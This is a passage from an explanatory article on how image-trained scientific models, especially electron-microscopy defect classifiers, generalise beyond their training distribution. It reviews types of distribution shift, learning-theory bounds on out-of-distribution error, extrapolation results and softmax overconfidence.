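# Generalisation beyond the training distribution in scientific models trained on images

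## How scientific models learn from labelled images

Generalisation beyond the training distribution is a model's ability to give correct answers about data that differ systematically from its training data. This ability matters for image models in most observational sciences. Astronomers, biologists, materials scientists, radiologists and meteorologists train models on images that people have already labelled, then use them to interpret new images, some of which show kinds of objects or events that do not appear in the training images.

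A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most current image models are neural networks, which chain together many layers of simple arithmetic and may have from thousands to billions of parameters.

### From measurement to training

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. A telescope camera records how much light fell on each pixel, a CT scanner estimates how strongly each small volume of the body absorbs X-rays, and a satellite measures brightness in several bands of wavelength. A weather map that gives temperature or pressure at regularly spaced points is also such an array. An electron microscope sends electrons through a thin specimen and outputs an array of counts. Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2023), in *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Machine Learning Analysis*, note that these counts depend on the detector's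 gain and the exact electron dose as well as on the specimen, so two pictures of the same crystal give different arrays. Noise is the part of that variation, random or instrumental, that carries no information about the object.

A label is the answer attached to an image, which may be a class, an outline or a physical quantity. Labels vary in how accurately they record the ground truth, which is the actual state of the object. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) treat a label as derived from the image if editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. A tumour outline drawn by eye meets this test, but a laboratory result from a biopsy does not, because editing the image would not change it. Labels drawn by eye include the errors people make in looking at the image. In *Performance, Successes and Limitations of Deep Learning Semantic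 Segmentation of Multiple Defects* (2021), two sets of labels for 107 electron micrographs contain 5,382 and 5,053 defects.

A network might sort electron-microscope images of a crystal, which is a regular lattice of atoms, into three types of defect. A defect is a departure from that regularity, and the three types are a single vacancy (one atom missing), a double vacancy (two atoms missing from the same column) and a dopant (a foreign atom in place of a native one). For each image, the network outputs a probability for each type, and the three probabilities add up to one. In *Context-Aware Deep Learning for Defect Classification in Atomic-Resolution STEM*, Dan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise these three defects, plus two kinds of undamaged site, using about 55 million simulated image patches of crystals one layer thick.

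The training set is the finite collection of images and labels from which the network learns. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i),

where θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of training images, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) for the probability that the network gives to the correct label y_i of image x_i. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds 2.3. An algorithm computes how the loss would change with each parameter, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

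The loss formula contains no term for atoms, so training strengthens any feature (a property of the image that the network computes and uses) that lowers the loss. Some features are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training set but have no stable link to the phenomenon. Sytwu and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that outline gold nanoparticles. A network trained on images from one microscope session did well on other images from that session but failed on sessions with nominally identical settings. Correcting the images for uneven illumination removed much of the problem, so the networks had evidently been using something specific to the session.

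To estimate performance, researchers hold back part of the labelled data as a test set and apply the finished network to it once. How widely that estimate applies depends on where the test images came from. Roberts, Haile and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation of Defects in Advanced STEM Images*, cut each of their steel micrographs into five regions, three for training, one for tuning and one for testing. Their network classified 91.6% of test pixels correctly for dislocations, which are line-shaped faults in the lattice. However, most pixels are background, and the overlap between predicted and labelled dislocations was only 44%. Both figures are valid for unseen pixels, but those pixels came from the same specimens, microscope and settings as the training pixels.

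### Distribution, support and coverage

The process that produced the training set could have produced other images, some more probable than others. The training distribution, written P(x, y), gives the probability of every pair of image x and label y. For the crystal network, it reflects the choice of specimens, the frequency of each defect, the microscope settings and the noise. Its support is the region of possible images with a probability above zero. Under some mathematical descriptions of noise, that includes every possible image, so in practice people use "support" to mean the region where the probability is not negligible.

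Coverage is how fully the finite training set samples the conditions and phenomena on which the network will be used. A dopant right at the crystal's edge may lie within the support of the training distribution but appear in none of the training images. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A different distribution can have the same support, for instance when the same defects occur in different proportions. Proofs that bound a model's error on new images usually assume that the images are in-distribution. Castro and colleagues point out that when the new distribution extends outside the training support, there are no guarantees about performance on the kinds of variation that the training data lack.

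The results of Dan and colleagues show that an in-distribution test can reveal little about how a network performs on other data. Two of their networks differed only in the number of examples processed per training step, and they scored 98.7% and 98.4% on held-out simulated patches. On real micrographs from one detector, with three experts' majority vote as the reference, the network with the slightly higher test score had an F1 score of 0.33 for dopants, while the other scored 0.97. (F1 combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the network reports; 1 is perfect.)

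### What can change between training and use

The most familiar problem is a change in recording conditions, such as the magnification, dose or detector, while the crystal stays the same. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. Sytwu and colleagues took images of 5-nanometre gold particles at three electron doses, and every network did worse on doses other than the one it was trained on. At higher doses the networks marked too much of the image as particle, and at lower doses too little, which would bias any later measurement of particle size. Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, trained over 12,000 networks on simulated micrographs with varying lens settings. Performance declined smoothly as the settings moved away from those in training, and the size of the decline was largely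 predictable from the microscope's optics. Some networks did better on new settings that transferred more information from the specimen to the image.

The frequency of the classes can also change while each class still looks the same. Medicine calls this prevalence shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at one site, 27 of 103 at another and 447 of 449 at a third. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how such a shift can change the best answer for the same image. Suppose dopants are ruled out and a double vacancy is twice as likely as a single one to produce a certain blurred patch. If the training set held equal numbers of both, the right probability for a double vacancy is 2/3. In a crystal where double vacancies are ten times rarer than single ones, the same patch gives odds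 of 2 × 1/10, or a probability of 1/6, so the best answer becomes a single vacancy. If the new frequencies are available, reweighting the classes corrects for this without any new images.

Generalisation is harder when the relationship between images and labels changes, even if the class frequencies stay the same. Two laboratories may draw the boundary between classes differently, or the physics may differ. Dan and colleagues give an example in tantalum diselenide, where switching to another detector reverses which of two kinds of atomic column looks brighter. A rule learned with one detector, such as "the bright columns are the metal", is then false with the other. They gave the network the material, beam energy and detector as additional inputs, and accuracy exceeded 98%. Without these inputs, it stayed at about 73% on both training and test data because similar patches had different correct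 labels.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of a change in meaning does not apply when the old and new distributions have different supports. The training distribution does not determine the label of an image it could never produce, so the image's new label cannot be compared with an old one.

The technical terms are used inconsistently. "Covariate shift" usually means a change in the images alone, "label shift" a change in class frequencies, and "concept shift" a change in what a given image implies about its label. But *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it for a change in the labelling but not the images. Distinguishing the types of shift matters more than what they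 are called, because the remedies differ. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that correcting for class frequency can make a model considerably worse when the shift was actually caused by a new scanner.

### Three grades of novelty

The object itself may also be new, and it can be new to different degrees.

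A new magnitude is a value of a familiar quantity outside the range seen in training. Suppose the training crystals were stretched by at most 2%, and a new one is stretched by 6%. The new crystal still contains vacancies, and the right answer is still among the three outputs, but the spacing and brightness of the surrounding atoms lie beyond anything in the training set. Networks can still perform well on such images. Sytwu and colleagues trained networks on gold particles averaging 2.2, 5 or 10 nanometres across and tested each network on the other sizes. All the networks, even those trained only on the smallest particles, did equally well on the 5- and 10-nanometre particles. Every network found the 2.2-nanometre images harder.

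A new combination puts known elements into an arrangement absent from the training set. For example, a vacancy may sit beside a dopant when the training images showed each only in isolation. Both labels apply, so a network that must choose one can identify at most one of the two defects. Such combinations occur in real materials. *Defect complexes in CrSBr revealed through electron microscopy and deep learning* (2025) describes a search of a magnetic crystal for single vacancies, vacancies joined across several sites, and vacancies accompanied by an atom lodged in a neighbouring column. The joined vacancies would be a new combination for the example network. The displaced atom would be more than a new combination, because none of the three training classes contains one.

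A familiar defect in an unfamiliar material is also a new combination, and one network has handled this with modest success. In *Quantifying dislocation-type defects in post irradiation examination via transfer learning*, Wu, Sharapov and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further, first on pictures of crops and artificial cavities, then on five annotated micrographs of a single alloy. The network found dislocation lines in a second alloy with an F1 of 0.59 and dislocation loops in a third with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 on new images of the alloy it had trained on. The scores for the new alloys are rough because each comes from one image, and one of those images was only partly labelled, but performance did not collapse on the new materials.

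A new kind is a phenomenon that fits none of the classes a model was trained on. The defects in *Learning-based Defect Recognition for Quasi-Periodic Microscope Images* (2020) include grain boundaries, where two differently oriented crystals meet, and amorphous regions, where the lattice order is lost. If the example network is given a grain boundary, it still divides a total probability of one among single vacancy, double vacancy and dopant, all of which are wrong. Labelling practice can also leave a phenomenon without a class. *Improving Combined Detection and Classification of TEM Defects* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses micrographs of irradiated alloys labelled for three defect types. The images may also contain line dislocations, but these are unlabelled, so training treats them as background.

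Differences between new objects and those in the training images are harder to measure than differences in imaging conditions. When Rangel DaCosta and Scott varied the chemistry and lattice symmetry of their simulated particles instead of the lens settings, performance no longer changed smoothly or consistently with their optical measure.

### Two meanings of generalisation

In machine learning, generalisation usually means good performance on unseen images from the same source. The crystal network generalises in this sense if it sorts held-out patches correctly. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, considers this too weak for science and reserves the word for accurate prediction beyond the scenarios used to calibrate the model. For comparison, an engineer can measure a metal's stiffness on a small test piece and use the number to design a bridge without needing to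 know how far the test piece was bent.

Rowan studies engineering mechanics models that map an input, such as a force or heat source, to a response, such as a displacement or temperature. The training region is a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains nearly all the training inputs. A model generalises if its error stays below a chosen threshold in some region of interest outside the training region.

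Rowan argues that a model must meet two conditions to generalise beyond its training data. First, the data must determine a single set of parameters. Neural networks fail this condition. Ten of them, started from different random parameters and trained on the same noiseless data, agreed inside the training region but disagreed outside it. Second, the model must have the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data. A straight line fitted to points from a parabola has a unique best slope but still makes wrong predictions. In Rowan's terms, a model that meets both conditions has recovered the mechanism, because its parameters represent physical processes such as diffusion or reaction.

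Rowan takes it as an empirical fact that the differential equations governing physical systems have few terms and do not nest one nonlinear function inside another. Deep neural networks consist of such nesting, so on this premise they never have the right form, however much data they get. Rowan illustrates this with an equation for a substance that spreads and reacts. Two methods that assumed an equation of the right type recovered it and predicted well outside the training region, while two that used neural networks fitted the training region but became inaccurate outside it.

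Rowan concedes that it is unclear how to prove the claim, and bases it on the remark that a model of the wrong form would need extraordinary luck to be right where it had no training. That seems too strong, because Rowan's own definition tolerates errors up to a threshold within a finite region, and a model of the wrong form can meet it. For example, a cubic polynomial fitted to a sine curve between −0.5 and 0.5 is still within 0.01 of it at 1, twice as far out. How far a model of the wrong form stays accurate has to be measured case by case. The demonstration also favours the equation-based methods, since the data came from a simulated equation whose terms were all available to them. Rowan also acknowledges that textbook equations may be simple partly because scientists find simple equations convenient to work with.

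Rowan expects the conclusions to hold outside engineering mechanics, but extending them to image classifiers is a big step, because no simple differential equation maps an array of counts to the label "dopant". The known physics describes how atoms produce an image, and Dan and colleagues already compute this when they simulate their training patches. A mechanistic model of the crystal would use that calculation to search for the arrangement of atoms that best reproduces the image. It could in principle describe a grain boundary without earlier examples of one, since a grain boundary is also an arrangement of atoms.

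## What theorems say about learning from a finite training set

Rowan argued informally that a model of the wrong form would need luck outside its training region. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs, includes related theorems. The oldest concern new images from the training distribution. Guarantees for images from other distributions always need a further assumption about how the training images relate to the images the model will be used on, and people can rarely check that assumption in full.

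### Images from the training distribution

The standard result comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension*. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image patch contains a vacancy. The learner starts with a class H of candidate functions, each of which gives an answer for every possible image. One of them, f, is correct everywhere. The learner receives m independent images from the training distribution with their correct labels, and picks any function h in H that matches all m labels. The theorem states how many images are enough:

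m ≥ (C·d/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

Here ε is the highest error rate the user will tolerate on new images, δ is the tolerated risk of an unlucky training set, and C is a fixed constant. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class H is. It is the size of the largest set of images for which H contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the training set is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new in-distribution images.

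The reasoning is easiest to follow for a finite class of N functions. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of images has a chance below (1 − ε)^m of matching all m training labels. The chance that at least one such function matches them all is therefore below N(1 − ε)^m, which is less than δ once m reaches (1/ε)·ln(N/δ). For a million functions, an error rate ε of 1% and a risk δ of 1%, about 1,840 images are enough. A class a thousand times larger needs only about 690 more.

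These numbers do not apply to image networks. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that modern networks typically have far too large a VC dimension, and far too small a training set, for such theorems to explain how well the networks do on new in-distribution images. The evidence that they do well comes from held-out test sets. The theorem also assumes error-free labels.

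### When an event is rarer in training than in use

Aaronson and colleagues extend the bound to a different distribution. Let P be the training distribution of images and Q the distribution in use. An event E is any set of possible images, such as those that show a dopant at the crystal's edge. The extension depends on the weight ratio,

r = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε,

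which measures how badly training can under-represent something that is common in use. (Strictly, r is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no smallest value.)

The proof takes one step. If h is wrong on a fraction ε or more of the images in use, those images form an event that P gives a probability of at least rε. So h is also wrong on at least a fraction rε of in-distribution images, and the classical bound excludes such functions if rε replaces ε:

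m ≥ (C·d/(rε)) · log(1/(δrε)).

Suppose that edge dopants make up 10% of the patches in use but 0.1% of the training distribution, and that no other kind of patch is more under-represented in training. Then r is 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and the learner needs about 100 times as many images as it would if the training set matched the conditions of use. Ten thousand training images would contain about 10 edge dopants instead of about 1,000. The logarithm in the full formula raises the factor to about 167 when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01.

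If edge dopants cannot occur under the training distribution, the ratio r is zero and no finite m satisfies the formula. The network might still be right about edge dopants, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Aaronson and colleagues consider a ratio of zero common in practice, because test data can include inputs that never occur in training.

The ratio can be zero for images even when nothing relevant has changed. Aaronson and colleagues imagine photographs of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel is always red in training and always yellow in use. A yellow top-left pixel has a probability of 0 in training and 1 in use, so r is zero, although the animals are the same. A new detector has the same effect if it adds any consistent artefact of its own to the images.

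Noise prevents this only formally. Gaussian noise gives every possible image some probability, so r is never exactly zero, but it can be extremely small. Suppose the training set consists of repeated 100 × 100-pixel images of one scene, and a new detector then raises every pixel by one standard deviation of the noise. The average of the 10,000 pixels fluctuates a hundredth as much as a single pixel, so it moves by 100 of its own standard deviations. Half of the new detector's images have an average at or above the new mean, but the probability of such an image in training is below 10^−2000.

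### Measuring the gap between two distributions

An older approach adds a penalty for the difference between the distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for every function h in H,

error in use ≤ error in training + Δ + λ,

where both errors are averages over the whole distribution. To find Δ, take any two functions in H and compare how often they disagree with each other under P and under Q. The largest such difference, over all pairs, is Δ. The other term, λ, is the lowest total error, in training plus in use, that any single function in H achieves. Researchers can estimate Δ from unlabelled images from the new source. They cannot estimate λ without labels for those images.

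This bound is also useless in the yellow-pixel example. One function might always label cats and dogs correctly, while another does so when the top-left pixel is red but gives the opposite label when it is yellow. The functions agree on every training photograph, where the pixel is red, but disagree on every new one, where it is yellow, so Δ is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Aaronson and colleagues say that the condition for a useful bound is virtually never met in the cases people care about.

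A larger training set does not reduce Δ, but it can still reduce the error in use. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) showed this in *Into the Danger Zone*, using a formula that gives the weight of an aircraft wing from ten design variables. They trained networks on values from a limited range of each variable and tested them on wider ranges. The out-of-distribution error was already much smaller than the measured distance between the two distributions, and it kept falling as the training set grew. A large discrepancy therefore makes this kind of bound uninformative, but it does not imply that the model is wrong.

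*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows limits on how far the conditions for such a theorem can be weakened. It considers learners that receive labelled training images and unlabelled images from the new source, and assumes that each image has the same correct label in both places. Even under that assumption, a guarantee requires both that the image distributions are similar and that some function in H does well on both. If either condition is missing, there are problems on which no algorithm succeeds reliably without labels from the new source.

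### Inside and outside the support

In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the support of the training distribution. They consider an infinite list of possible inputs and a class of yes-or-no functions, one of which is correct.

The positive theorem applies when the class of functions is finite and the training distribution gives every input some probability. The same training set size then works for every correct function and every distribution in use, making the error in use as small as desired with high probability. This is because any two functions in the class differ on some set of inputs, and the training examples will eventually include an input from that set. If the class has M functions and α is the smallest probability of any such set, the chance that n training inputs miss at least one of these sets is below M(M − 1)(1 −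 α)^n. With ten functions, two of which differ on only one input in a million, about 9 million examples bring that chance down to 1%.

A finite class is a mild assumption, since a network whose parameters are 32-bit numbers has only finitely many settings. The assumption about the support is more demanding, because an input can have positive probability and still be so rare that no training set will ever contain it, as in the brightness example.

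The negative theorem covers the case where every input has some probability in use but some inputs have none in training. For any class of at least three functions, there is a training distribution, spread over infinitely many inputs, on which every learner can fail. However large the training set, the class contains at least one function for which, if it is the correct one, the learner's error in use exceeds a fixed level with probability at least one half.

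The proof is mostly counting. With three functions and two possible answers, at least two of the functions agree on any input. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of functions, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, the learner receives the same data whichever of the two functions is correct, and has to respond in the same way. Wherever the two functions differ, its answer is wrong for one of them. In the crystal example, one function might recognise vacancies correctly everywhere, and another might do the same except beside grain boundaries, where it gives the opposite answer. Both give the same answers on training images without grain boundaries, so the learner cannot tell from those images which function is correct.

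This theorem establishes that at least one incomplete training distribution is harmful, but others may be harmless. If the training images include a reliable difference between every pair of candidate functions, gaps elsewhere do not matter. The argument also requires both functions to be real candidates. A microscopist who can exclude the second function on physical grounds removes the ambiguity, but does so with knowledge from outside the training set. Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a related theorem. For any class of more than two functions and any number of training inputs, the inputs can be divided between training and use so that no learner is right about every function in the class. A guarantee must therefore cover both the class and the way training differs from use.

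This last theorem assumes infinitely many inputs. Digital images of a fixed size are finite in number, so in principle it does not apply to them, but the number is so large that this makes no difference in practice. There are about 10^24,082 possible images with 100 × 100 pixels and 256 levels of grey.

### Two processes that agree on the training data

Noise can make two explanations indistinguishable even when they differ slightly on the training inputs. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, call two processes observationally equivalent on a training window if the root-mean-square difference between them there is within a set tolerance. Their simplest example compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

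x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

which consists of the first five terms of the infinite series for the sine. Between −π and π the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on exact sine values between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the average error was 0.3% of the sine's average size inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the range. These inputs repeat every 2π, so every point outside the range produces the same inputs as some point inside it.

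The second network's success is unsurprising, since one of its inputs was the answer. But the two networks fitted the training window equally well, so their training error could not be used to tell which would work outside it. The periodic inputs help only if the process is periodic. If the true function is the polynomial, the same predictions are wrong by 99.8%.

Earlier training on other data can supply such an assumption without anyone stating it. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine values to TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other time series. It continued the curve with an error of 8.9%, without periodic inputs. When they gave it values from the polynomial, its output was still close to a sine, differing from the sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial by 99.8%.

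The same pattern appears in real observations. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, then used them to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. A network that received each planet's distance and its star's mass had an error of 79.0% on the distant planets. A linear fit to the logarithms of the same quantities had an error of only 3.8%, because Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to its distance and its star's mass, is linear in logarithms. A network that received the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%. Accurate prediction here required both suitable inputs and a model that extended the linear relationship beyond the training data.

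Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can choose between two processes. Suppose n measurements come from one of two known processes whose root-mean-square difference on the training window is at most g, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any test that uses only these measurements, the probability of choosing correctly, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

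Φ(√n · g/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 10,000 measurements, a difference of 0.001 and noise of 0.1, the expression in brackets is 100 × 0.001/0.2, or 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. No test, however clever, is guaranteed to be right more than about 69% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The limit does not reach 95% until there are about 108,000 measurements. If the noise is ten times stronger, 10,000 measurements allow only 52%. If the two processes agree exactly on the window, the limit stays at 50% for any number of measurements, which is the situation in the out-of-support theorem.

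This limit does not explain the sine example, because the sine values had no noise and a test could in principle have told the curves apart. Yet ordinary methods can fail even where the theorem allows them to succeed. In a related experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and selects the candidate that best predicts it. Cross-validation selected polynomial inputs over periodic ones in 56 of 300 trials, while a comparison on points just outside the window always selected the periodic ones.

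Aguilar and colleagues also give two conditions under which extrapolation is exact. The class must contain a function that matches the true process on all inputs, including those outside the window, and noiseless training data must single that function out. These are close to Rowan's two conditions, but Aguilar and colleagues claim only that they are sufficient, not that they are necessary. A good fit to the training set cannot confirm the first condition, because it covers inputs for which nobody has data. In a simulated periodic problem, a 10% mistake in the assumed frequency raised the typical error outside the window from 0.008 to 0.258, while the error inside it fell from 0.008 to 0.004. Partial knowledge can also increase the error. When four variables interacted and only some of them had the correct periodic inputs, the error was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for a network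 with no periodic inputs.

Most image tasks have no known equivalent of the sine and cosine, although physics sometimes supplies part of one. For example, Aguilar and colleagues used a model of how dyes absorb light to standardise the colours of tissue images.

### Whether a new image lies between the training images

The periodic inputs turned a problem outside the training range into one inside it, but researchers disagree about whether networks ever work inside the range of their training images. That range is usually defined as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those images.

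Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points needed to enclose a new one grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d. That is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. They found test images outside the hull in standard collections of photographs and handwritten digits, whether they used pixels or features computed by networks. If extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, a network extrapolates even on in-distribution images, often very well.

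In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, and Local Generalization in Common Neural Networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the relevant space has far fewer dimensions. He used a second network to compress the outputs of a network's last hidden layer into the few coordinates needed to reconstruct them. In those coordinates, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and better networks needed fewer coordinates. He also found that an image's closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull.

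The two findings are compatible because they concern different descriptions of the same images. Balestriero and colleagues are right about pixels, and their result is a good reason not to define out-of-distribution images as those outside the hull, since that would include almost every held-out test image. Bonnasse-Gahot is right that a network can place new images among old ones in a compressed description. Neither result shows whether the network's answer is correct. The point x = 2.5π lies outside the training window, but it has the same sine and cosine as x = 0.5π, which lies inside. Treating the two points alike gives the right answer if the process is a sine and a badly wrong one if it is the polynomial. Similarly, a network might place a grain boundary among the vacancies because it computes no feature that separates them.

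Rowan's convex training region makes more sense for forces than for micrographs, because a value between two forces is another possible force, while the average of two micrographs is usually a double exposure that no specimen would produce.

### Transfer when the relevant features stay the same

The yellow pixel ruined the earlier bounds because they count every difference between training and use. Aaronson and colleagues prove a better result for functions that ignore most of their input. Describe each image by n features, and suppose that the correct function f depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only functions that also depend on at most k features, and chooses one, h, that fits the training set. Let A be the set of features that f or h depends on, which has at most 2k members. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and in use, then h is wrong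 on at most a fraction ε of images in use, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

m ≥ C · ((d + k·log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

Here d is the VC dimension of the functions on k features. The other features may change without limit. The term k·log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For five relevant features out of 10,000 it is about 46, and doubling the number of features raises it by only about 3.5.

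The condition must include the features that h uses as well as those f uses. The rule that reverses its answer when the top-left pixel is yellow fits every training photograph but is always wrong in use, although the animals have not changed. A preference for functions with fewer features favours the simpler rule, but does not guarantee that the learner finds it if both rules use at most k features.

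A second version requires only approximate agreement. It applies the weight ratio r to the features in A alone, and the number of images needed again grows as 1/r. A third allows imperfect labels and bounds the error in use by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class and λ is defined as before. Suppose the best function disagrees with 1% of the labels in training and 1% in use. Then opt + λ is 3%. With exact agreement on the relevant features, r is 1 and the bound is 3% plus ε. With r at 0.01, poor coverage multiplies the 3% by 100, so the bound exceeds 300% and guarantees nothing.

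Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with census tables. They trained models to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year and tested them on Texans. Models that used about 101 of the 711 columns had the highest accuracy in Texas, 86.8%, while those that used nearly all the columns reached only 77.3%. Both groups were equally accurate on held-out Californians, at about 88%. This association does not verify the theorem's condition, which concerns the columns jointly, because they compared the two states one column at a time. They also did not know which columns the correct function depends on.

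Choosing features is a further difficulty with images. Individual pixels are unsuitable because a vacancy may appear anywhere in the frame, so the correct answer depends on all of them. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for functions that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. This is closer to what the first layer of a network computes, but a few fixed sums are unlikely to reveal a vacancy at an unknown position. The theorem fits better if the image has already been reduced to physical measurements, such as the brightness and spacing of atomic columns. Researchers could then check part of the condition by comparing the measurements that h uses between training images and unlabelled new images. They would still have to assume they knew which measurements the correct answer depends on.

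Even where the condition holds, it covers changes in how images are recorded far better than it covers new phenomena. A new detector may leave the relevant measurements unchanged. But the required agreement fails if a relevant measurement takes a new magnitude, if relevant measurements occur in a new combination, or if a new kind of object has relevant measurements unlike any in training.

### Extrapolation for very smooth functions

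A guarantee for magnitudes outside the training range requires an assumption that links the function's values there to its values inside the range. Ordinary smoothness is too weak, because a smooth curve can turn in any direction just past the last training point. Adcock and colleagues assume that the function is holomorphic, meaning it extends to complex numbers and equals its Taylor series near every point. Its values on any short interval then determine it wherever it extends, so in principle exact data from the training range would be enough.

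Real data contain errors, and extrapolation amplifies them. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a polynomial of degree n fits them. Outside that range, at a distance ω from the centre, errors in the fit can grow roughly as (ω + √(ω² − 1))^n. For a polynomial of degree 10 at ω = 1.5, the errors can grow by a factor of about 15,000. A polynomial of lower degree amplifies errors less but approximates the underlying function less closely.

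This trade-off can be severe even for the sine, which is holomorphic everywhere. Its Taylor polynomial of degree 25 stays within 0.02 of it out to 3π. But the training window ends at π, and the amplification at 3π for a fitted polynomial of the same degree can reach about 10^19.

Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is nevertheless possible for some functions of many variables. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every variable, and the test inputs lie in a larger box, whose permitted size depends on how smooth the function is. With m training examples, the largest error anywhere in the box is, with high probability, at most of the order of

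(m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + a term for noise,

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for smoother functions. When p is 1/2, for example, the first term shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m. If the box extends equally far in every variable, the error falls at the same rate, apart from constants, as it does inside the training range. The result holds for any distribution within the box, including one that never overlaps with training. The weight ratio can therefore be zero and the discrepancy large, because the assumption about the function does the work that overlap does in the other theorems.

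In experiments with ordinary networks, Adcock and colleagues found that error fell steadily as training data increased, but more slowly outside the training range. For an electrical circuit formula, the error with m training samples shrank roughly as m^−0.4 inside the range and as m^−0.19 when the test range was 1.3 times as wide. At those rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data inside the range and about 38 times as much in the wider one. In another test, with polynomials in 32 variables, the theorem guaranteed improvement only up to a range about 1.34 times as wide, but the fits kept improving at 1.8 times. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, although tests on particular functions cannot show what happens in the worst case.

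The theorem also has practical limits. The polynomial method behind it is generally too slow to compute, it covers only specially constructed networks, and the user must know in advance how far the test inputs extend. The networks in the experiments improved without this information, and the theory does not yet explain why.

Of these experiments, the one most like an image problem models water seeping through porous ground. The input is a map of how easily water passes through each point, and the output is a map of pressure. Adcock and colleagues trained networks on smoothly varying maps and tested them on maps made of uniform patches with sharp edges. The error still fell as the training set grew, though slowly. This is evidence that a network can handle inputs that look very different from its training images when the underlying equation stays the same.

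Image classification does not directly meet the theorem's assumption, because a class label jumps between values and a holomorphic function cannot jump. An estimate of a continuous quantity, such as a particle's diameter, might meet it, but no finite training set could confirm that, since functions with and without the property can fit the same data equally well. Support for the assumption has to come from the physics. For example, mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations with variable parameters are holomorphic functions of those parameters.

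## Why no training set covers an open-ended range of phenomena

The theorems don't establish how much a real training set misses. A common argument that it always misses something important has four parts: a classifier can only answer from its list of classes, every sample leaves some classes out, combinations of conditions outnumber the images in any collection, and rare phenomena take very large amounts of data to learn. Each part holds within limits, and those limits determine how far it is enough for a training set to cover only the laws and components that phenomena share.

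### Classifiers with a fixed list of classes

Most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns one score per class into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes and z_k is the score for class k. Suppose the crystal network receives a grain boundary and computes scores of 2 for a single vacancy, 6 for a double vacancy and 1 for a dopant. The exponentials are about 7.4, 403.4 and 2.7, so the network reports a double vacancy with a probability of 98%. Scores of −8, −4 and −9 would give exactly the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. An image that matches none of the classes well can therefore still get a confident label.

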